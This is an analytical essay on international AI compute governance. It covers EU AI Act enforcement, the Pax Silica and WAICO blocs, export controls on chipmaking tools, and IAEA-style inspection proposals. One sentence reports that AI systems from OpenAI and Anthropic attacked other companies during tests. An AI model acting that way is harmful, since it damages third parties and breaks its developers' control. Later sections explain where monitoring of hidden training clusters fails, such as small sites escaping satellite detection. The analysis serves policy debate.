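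EU courts sometimes overturn decisions against powerful companies, but this can take more than a decade. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using its dominance of the processor market to shut out AMD. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. For an AI developer whose model had been taken off the market, getting the decision suspended early would matter far more than winning after a decade.

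A company that builds products on somebody else's model can complain to the AI Office, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing them. Members of the public have weaker rights. They can use the complaint tool, but they would find it hard to sue because EU courts normally require them to show that a decision affects them individually.

### How far the Act reaches American and Chinese developers

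The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there. Because fines depend on worldwide turnover, an American company cannot limit its potential fines by keeping its European business small. But foreign companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek can challenge the Commission in the same courts as European companies.

The Commission has power over these companies mainly because they want to sell in Europe. A developer that stays out of the European market can largely ignore the Commission, and one that dislikes a decision can withdraw its model and still offer it elsewhere. It is less certain how far the Act covers a model used only internally. Yet such a model can do damage before anyone sells it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their systems attacked other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos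 von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

A recall also has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies have done. The Commission could still fine the developer.

The Commission would also struggle to find a developer that did not report crossing the threshold, because it relies on developers' own figures, as Ansari found. It can demand records and inspect the computers that host a finished model, but the model may have been trained on different computers. Those will often be in another country, in a data centre owned by an American cloud company.

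The American government has also shown that it will resist EU penalties on its companies. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in July 2026 under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission softened its AI enforcement to avoid American retaliation, it would be yielding to pressure rather than being held accountable for its conduct. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones, but European developers would still need American-designed chips.

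## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, probably partly because Europe needs American-designed chips. The United States had launched this group of states six months earlier to protect the supply chains behind AI. Three weeks after the EU joined, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Joining Pax Silica brings a country closer to the makers of AI chips but gives it no vote on who receives them. WAICO's members have few advanced chips to share.

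| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Start | Declaration of December 2025 | Agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Size in November 2026 | 26 signatories | 37 members |
| Legal form | Non-binding political declaration | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | International cooperation on AI and its governance |

The November figures come from The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial that compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The editorial also gives reasons to doubt the comparison, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Australia agreed to AI safety talks with China within days of signing Pax Silica's latest declaration.

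### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Jacob Helberg, the American Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster. Some accounts also count Britain as a founder. The State Department said the group would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to pressure a country. The department denied wanting to isolate anyone, but China is plainly the supplier that worries members most. In 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*, an opinion article from the United Arab Emirates.

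Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica along with the EU. XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Helberg told the Financial Times the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation. He also presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which in his view could lead countries to spend money duplicating one another's technology. The same week, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI's opportunities. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes one practical project, Pax Pass, which would speed up members' shipments of AI equipment through Panama by approving them in advance and verifying the cargo.

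The group's fullest statement so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, names two things that members should protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. The definition covers those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over members, if they stole or otherwise acquired them.
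- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

VOA reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but the declaration's text is less definite. It calls protection "a shared endeavor" and reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce members' "respective policies", but it doesn't oblige anyone to inspect cargo, share customs records or prosecute smugglers. If an official in Singapore suspects a local company of sending servers to China, the declaration gives that official no new power to stop it.

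Five proposed working groups may produce more specific commitments. One would deal with supply chain cooperation, another with "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and a third with the security of AI itself. At the meeting in San Francisco, governments discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

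No EU country was among the ten signatories. EU governments had complained beforehand that the definitions were vague and might limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The declaration gives some grounds for this concern because it supports protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access", which an American developer might apply to the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Turkish outlet Anews. The Standard still reported ten signatories after that week.

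### Who decides about chips inside Pax Silica

The San Francisco Declaration contains no voting rule and no method for sharing out chips, so members other than the United States have no vote on who may buy Nvidia's or AMD's products. Some of them, notably the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, control certain steps in making those products. Each can block exports under its own laws, but none can order the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve an export.

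Membership did not exempt countries from American controls either. BIS issued its November rule within a day of the signing in San Francisco. Its licence requirements cover Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two of the ten governments that had just called themselves "aligned partners". BIS had a plausible reason to worry about Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. But the declaration gave neither government a right to be consulted beforehand or to challenge the rule.

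Allies may still influence American policy informally. The working groups will give allied officials regular contact with their American counterparts, who may want to keep the allies cooperative. This contact is at most consultation, which falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

### The Match Act as a test of the alliance

The Match Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would put much more pressure on allies. It covers chipmaking machines rather than chips. American toolmakers already face controls on sales to China, and the bill's supporters want to stop Chinese factories from buying similar machines elsewhere. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2026.

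Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how the Senate version would work:

1. The administration would first negotiate with allies to get them to adopt comparable restrictions.
2. It would have 150 days after the bill became law to determine whether this had succeeded, and could extend the period by up to 90 days under certain conditions.
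3. If diplomacy had run its course and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on certain equipment from foreign manufacturers.
4. Suppliers would also need licences to repair machines or update their software at designated Chinese factories, and Commerce would have a policy of refusing them.

If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the longest deadline will fall in August 2027. The United States can pressure foreign toolmakers this way because their machines usually depend on American technology. ASML, for example, gets light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego.

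The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the controls to the company's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), the Match Act would cover most of the remaining DUV machines, and Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors.

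The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that European controls are effective and that "there is no leakage". This is compatible with the American complaint, because Chinese companies could buy many of these machines legally, and controls with no leaks would still have allowed the sales.

The effect of a wider ban is harder to judge. SMIC's method is slow and expensive, and only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told the publication that Chinese manufacturers are "not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. That suggests the existing controls already limit the quality of Chinese chips. The bill's supporters could answer that more machines would still let China make more chips of the same quality.

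A ban would also do harm outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML got 19% of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and some American and Japanese toolmakers depend on China even more. These companies' sales in China help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. ASML's chief financial officer argues that tighter restrictions would speed this up. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the market figures are consistent with his argument.

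On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing. Five days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers objected directly to the American trade representative, who had joined by video. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report, quotes Šefčovič as saying afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Four days after the meeting, Eastland reported that congressional negotiators had agreed to include the Match Act in the defence bill.

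Supporters of the Match Act can reasonably say that allies should share the burden. If American companies give up sales to China and Dutch or Japanese companies take them over, China still gets the machines and the American companies lose business. This is a good reason to negotiate, and a deadline can stop an ally from delaying indefinitely. But under the Act, the Netherlands would negotiate knowing that Washington could impose much the same restrictions if the talks failed. ASML would lose the sales whether the Dutch government adopted the ban itself or left it to American regulations.

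Dutch voters would also lose some control over decisions on ASML's export licences. Their parliament can dismiss a minister who handles the licences badly, but it has no such power over an American official who refuses one. The Netherlands could still leave Pax Silica, but leaving would not free ASML from American export law.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, but no other government publicly committed to it until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation has since gained members and now includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam.

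*Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the countries agreed to make WAICO an independent organisation headquartered in Shanghai and guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, keep AI development safe and fair, and spread the benefits to everyone. It is to work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase Chinese diplomats have long used for other projects, including the Belt and Road Initiative.

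None of these aims involves licensing chips, inspecting data centres or limiting training runs. The summary also leaves out how members vote, who pays and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. These details would show how much the other members could constrain China. If each state had one vote, the other 36 could outvote China. If decisions required unanimity, every member would have a veto, including China. If China paid most of the budget, it might get its way under either rule, because the staff would depend on its money.

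WAICO's members also have little hardware to distribute, since even China is short of advanced chips. China can more easily offer other members training, technical standards and models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's. A government with a modest data centre could run some of these models without relying on an American cloud company, but it would still need a supplier of chips.

Many members of the World AI Cooperation Organization use American chips. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have joined the China-led organisation, but under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, their cloud companies need the US government's permission to expand.

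China's foreign ministry criticised the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was signed. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". The declaration doesn't name China, but its reference to hostile actors makes it fairly clear that it is aimed at China. China has also used exclusion itself, by restricting exports of rare earths despite the principle of shared benefits.

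### Which countries have the chips

Governments can most easily regulate computers on their own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to find out which governments have that opportunity. They used the websites and customer interfaces of three large American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list all their cloud regions in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers can choose which region runs their work.

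For each region, the researchers recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips. They found 187 regions in 39 countries or territories, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, which together is almost as many as the rest of the world had. The researchers then grouped countries by the best chip available in each.

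| Group | Number of countries | Best chips for rent in 2023 | What a government could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, counting the United States and China | A100 (2020) or H100 (launched for cloud use in 2023) | Training as well as use of AI models |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017) | Mainly the use of finished models |
| Compute Desert | All the others | None | Neither, through public cloud data centres |

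A government in the Compute North could, for example, require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training started in a local data centre. Brazil, in the Compute South, could refuse to let an unsafe finished model run on local machines but would have much less influence over how developers trained it. The Compute Desert included some rich countries, such as Norway, and every country below the upper-middle-income level.

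Eight of the ten countries that later signed the San Francisco Declaration were in the Compute North. The other two, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had cloud regions but none of the listed chips. Among WAICO's members, China was in the Compute North; Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were in the Compute South; and Russia, Cuba, Venezuela and Vietnam were in the Compute Desert.

The survey recorded which regions had AI chips but not how many, which cloud companies would not disclose. A region with a few dozen chips therefore counted as much as one with tens of thousands. The survey also left out Google's TPUs and private data centres such as Meta's. These limits made China look stronger than it was. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but most offered only the V100, and none offered the H100. In Epoch AI's later estimate, which counts computing power instead of regions,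 the United States is far ahead of China, and all other countries together account for about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022.

Some countries have moved up since 2023. The United Arab Emirates and the United States are developing an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than twice what all of OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025. Few countries can afford this. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who suggested why the gap might last. Developers can usually send a training job to the United States without losing performance, so cloud companies have little reason to build large training clusters elsewhere. They put chips near users for services such as voice assistants, where delays are annoying, but older chips are often good enough.

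A country that hosts a large data centre may have only partial control over it. The government can inspect an Amazon data centre, for example, but Amazon must also obey American law. That law lets police obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds abroad, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to the chips.

### How countries with few chips can influence the rules

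Countries in the Compute Desert could have to live under rules they didn't help make. A bank in Kenya that uses an American model relies on American rules about how the developer may train it, and often on a third country's rules about the data centre that runs it. Kenya's government can forbid the bank to use the model, but it can't inspect the computers or require a change in training. If safety rules come to depend on chips, countries without them will have even less influence.

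Al Bayan defends Pax Silica by arguing that countries that help supply and run the industry can gain a say in its rules. The Emirates had money, ports and energy to contribute. Before the country joined, an Emirati state investment company had also put $600 million into a critical minerals venture. The article predicts that members will negotiate over which technologies deserve protection and the terms on which equipment and money may move between member countries.

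This may work for countries that have something the others need. Argentina's lithium and the Philippines' nickel could give them some bargaining power. A country with neither minerals nor money gains no influence, and the November rule shows that even the Emirates cannot count on being treated as an equal. A harsher critique from the French outlet Mediapart, translated in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, claims that the EU has accepted a form of vassalage to the United States by joining. That overstates what a non-binding declaration can do. The EU can still fine American developers under the AI Act, and the Dutch government can still decide under Dutch law what ASML exports. The Match Act would support the critics' argument more than anything in the declaration does.

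WAICO invites countries to take part whether or not they have chips. The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation reflects the aspirations of the Global South and will help close the gap in access to AI. Membership would benefit Kenya if members could put proposals on the agenda and vote on them. But the organisation has no known power over the American companies that own most of the world's AI chips, and China has not promised to submit its own data centres to the members' judgement.

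The United Nations offers a route open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and report annually on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and others once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs produce a non-binding summary of the discussion.

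In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each small state's vote counted as much as the American one, which is not the case under Pax Silica or American export licensing. But the vote only decided who would study AI and gave small states no say over who could buy chips. Both UN bodies also deal only with non-military uses, although governments justify chip controls mainly by military risks.

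The panel could still help countries in Kenya's position by publishing independent evidence on where the world's compute is and who can use it. But it cannot demand that evidence, and cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. National laws could require operators to disclose some of it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

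## An international inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

Several proposals would have every government declare its data centres and let international inspectors check the declarations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries do with nuclear material. The idea has some support in the industry. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that at a Senate hearing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the United States to lead the creation of an international agency to verify the use of compute. Such a system would also need somebody to judge what the inspectors find and act on that judgement.

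### How the IAEA holds a state to account

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Its authority to inspect most countries comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty not to acquire them, and accept checks on all their nuclear material. The process has four steps:

1. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares its stocks, and any changes in them, to the agency.
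2. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the accounts. They monitor more than 700 facilities.
3. If something is wrong, the agency's Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its obligations, and no member has a veto.
4. The Board reports a breach to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Here the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

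The Board is a forum in Bovens's sense, although another body imposes the consequences. The agency's staff also answer to the Board, because it appoints the Director General with the member states' approval. The outgoing Board chooses 13 members of the next Board, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the member states together elect the other 22, which gives small countries some say in who judges them.

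IAEA enforcement can be slow. Iranian exiles revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach in 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The Board again found Iran in breach in June 2025. Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites the next day without the Security Council's authorisation, and the United States did the same nine days later.

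North Korea got further. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors into two sites that they suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. The Board reported this to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and in 2006 the country tested a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty. The IAEA has been much better at establishing that a state is cheating than other bodies have been at stopping it.

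### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The United States had proposed something much stronger in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and to license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. States that broke the rules would be punished, and Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

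The Soviet Union replied that states should first ban and destroy the bombs, and arrange the controls afterwards. Each side had good reason to distrust the other's sequence. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Most UN members at the time sided with Washington, so it could expect to lose any vote it could not veto.

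The Commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The eventual IAEA owned none of the world's reactors or mines and left the veto in place. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from Baruch's plan to the speech in which President Eisenhower revived the idea, and another four before the agency's statute took effect. They doubt that governments have that long to agree on AI.

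### Who would vote and who would enforce

Three proposals show how differently people would adapt this model to chips.

The most modest proposal, posted on an internet forum, is for an international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to stop anyone from training a model above an agreed size. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and believe that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if developers build it with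 anything like present methods.

| | Non-profit register | Pause button | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | None | About 10²⁵ FLOP at first | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who votes | Not settled | Not settled; possible hosts include the G7, the OECD and the UN | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who enforces | National regulators | National customs, export and licensing agencies | Any member state, by force as a last resort |

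All three begin with a register. The non-profit would record each chip when it was made and whenever it was sold, rented or destroyed. To encourage honest reporting, the manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, which later owners would get back over five years. On a $40,000 chip the deposit would be $2,000, refunded at $400 a year. An unclaimed deposit would be a sign that a chip might have gone missing. Such a scheme could start without a treaty, because it needs the cooperation of only the few companies that make the chips. But a $2,000 deposit would not deter a smuggler who could make a larger profit by reselling the chip in China.

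The non-profit would normally publish its register, so journalists, researchers and small states could consult it as easily as the US government could. This would help outsiders more than anything in the other two proposals. However, companies would object to revealing their purchases, and thieves might learn where valuable shipments are.

Under the pause button, manufacturers would report how many chips they made and who bought them, and governments could limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with the annual US production quotas for controlled drugs. The international body might have no formal power over states. It would mostly flag suspicious behaviour, leaving governments to seize chips, refuse export licences or cut the offender off from software updates and chipmaking machines. The countries that control the supply chain today would therefore still do most of the enforcement.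 A small importer would find it hard to resist them, but it is unclear who would enforce the rules against the United States.

### How the draft treaty would work

The draft treaty follows the IAEA's steps most closely. Within 120 days, each member state would have to find every group of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared data centre and list the chips by serial number. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had confirmed its destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and owners of small clusters could go on using them remotely.

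Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how much training somebody could do without supervision. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that developers achieve half of that:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft treaty would let anyone train a model freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would first have to show the authorities all its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would forbid training except for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

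The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which developers must notify the European Commission. It would have outlawed even DeepSeek's V3. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further only up to 10²³ FLOP.

An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the system, and those two could admit others. The Council would appoint and could dismiss the Director-General of a technical body, which would track the chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council would act only by consensus and could amend the treaty without the agreement of countries in the treaty but not on the Council. Those countries could raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend a review conference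 every three years.

The small Council gives Kenya or Brazil less influence than it can have at the IAEA, whose Board includes elected members and decides by vote. Scher and colleagues justify the Council's size by pointing out that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers, and that the rules are easier to adjust quickly when few governments must consent. These are good reasons to require American and Chinese agreement to the treaty, but they don't explain why no other member should have a vote on amendments that bind it.

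### Inspections and the finding of a breach

If a member state suspected a secret data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft treaty instead requires the consent of every Council member, with no exception for a member under suspicion, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory.

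The same difficulty arises when the Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty. If it finds a breach, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions. But it could hardly find against the United States or China unless that government agreed. The draft therefore restores the veto that Baruch tried to remove, and applies it at an earlier stage than in the IAEA system, where no state can veto the finding itself.

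The draft addresses this by letting the two powers monitor each other. Each would verify compliance itself using satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned. Neither could stop the other from reaching its own conclusion. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and the right to asylum abroad, which could matter a great deal because a secret training project needs skilled staff who could report it.

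Under Article XII, a member state with "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the state would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action only afterwards, and a Council member that had carried out the action could block any finding against itself.

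Scher and colleagues argue that states would act to protect themselves anyway, so it is better to write down when they may do so and require them to explain their actions. They cite the strikes on Iran as a precedent. A written rule might discourage some attacks, but it could also make others look lawful. The draft bases the power on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The threat would also be very unequal. The United States might bomb a data centre in a weak country but would be far more reluctant to bomb one in China, which could respond with nuclear weapons.

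### Which checks would work today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposals, including the pause button proposal, which Koopmanschap helped to write. It examines whether inspectors could supervise declared chips, track new ones and find hidden ones, and whether each task would remain possible if ever smaller groups of chips became dangerous.

Supervising declared chips looks feasible if governments allow it. Inspectors can stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' electricity use and network traffic. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that these measures together would be enough but have not tested this. Less intrusive methods are further from ready. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, software that makes a chip stop after a set amount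 of computing could be ready within a year but would be fairly easy to defeat, while tamper-proof hardware that enforces such limits needs several more years of research.

New AI chips are also fairly easy to track, because nearly all come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. As a last resort, governments could halt production at a factory that refused monitoring. International inspectors could work in these factories despite Taiwan's disputed status. Taiwan does not belong to the IAEA, but it admits the agency's inspectors under an agreement that also includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

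Finding hidden chips is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the small size and ordinary cooling of such sites are convincing reasons for the failure.

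How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Two of the other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The times below assume that each chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in the earlier calculation for the EU threshold. With 8-bit numbers, training could be more than twice as fast.

| H100s at hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Could satellites find it? |
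|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes, and it would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years | No |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since any site that could break it within a year would be very large. They could do little to enforce the draft treaty's limit, which somebody could break in less than a year with a container of chips. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and intelligence. The records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators would still be unable to trace the owners of about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count.

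Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, so the limit would have to fall as well. To slow this trend, they would also ban research that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute needed to train it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside companies that used to develop AI.

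Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts revise the limit regularly, which is less oppressive but would eventually lower it to cover clusters too small for anyone to find. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their system to monitor and control people, but reply that without it a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is less convincing to those who think superintelligence is unlikely, and a government that doubts it would have little reason to let a rival question its scientists.

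### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Like uranium, AI chips are physical goods from an industry with few suppliers, and their most dangerous uses require large quantities. But a chip inspectorate would have a harder job than the IAEA.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model may keep falling. The IAEA plans its inspections with the aim of detecting the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within about a month, but a forbidden training run could take only days. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface in a factory and find particles that show how far uranium was enriched there months or years before. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a finished training run, so inspectors would need records that the operator had been unable to alter.

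Private companies own most chips and use them for ordinary business. The same processor can run a hospital's software and train a new model on the same day, whereas a power station's low-enriched fuel cannot be used directly in a bomb. Industry led 32 of the 35 most significant advances in machine learning in 2022, according to figures cited by Bernabei and colleagues. Governments that agreed to inspections would therefore be giving up companies' secrets as well as their own. In 2016 Apple fought an American demand that it help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI found another way in before a court could settle the question. A company might fight harder to stop Chinese inspectors from seeing its training code.

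Bernabei and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors collect. They might learn whether a run had crossed the compute limit, or take snapshots of the model's weights, but would not copy the training data. The compute total would reveal fairly little, but anyone who stole a complete snapshot of the weights would have the developer's main product. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, much as the IAEA must protect industrial secrets, but an expert inspector could still remember a technique they had seen.

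Military sites pose the most serious problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and keep their weapons sites closed. An inspectorate for chips could not make the same exception, because most AI computing power is in the United States and China, and exempting their military sites would leave the most likely places for a secret project uninspected.

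Arms control between rivals shows that such inspections are possible. Under a 1991 treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's missile bases and related sites. They could count missiles without learning much about how the weapons worked, but inspectors who wanted to know what a military computer was doing would have to see much more. A government can also end this access easily, as Russia showed in 2023 when it suspended its part in the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries.

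### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept inspectors

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign their treaty. The two governments have since begun to talk. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but it gives neither side a right to check what the other says.

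When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, both sides spoke of minimal safeguards without defining them. Trump said there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The American rule against supplying large foreign data centres for Chinese customers took effect the same day.

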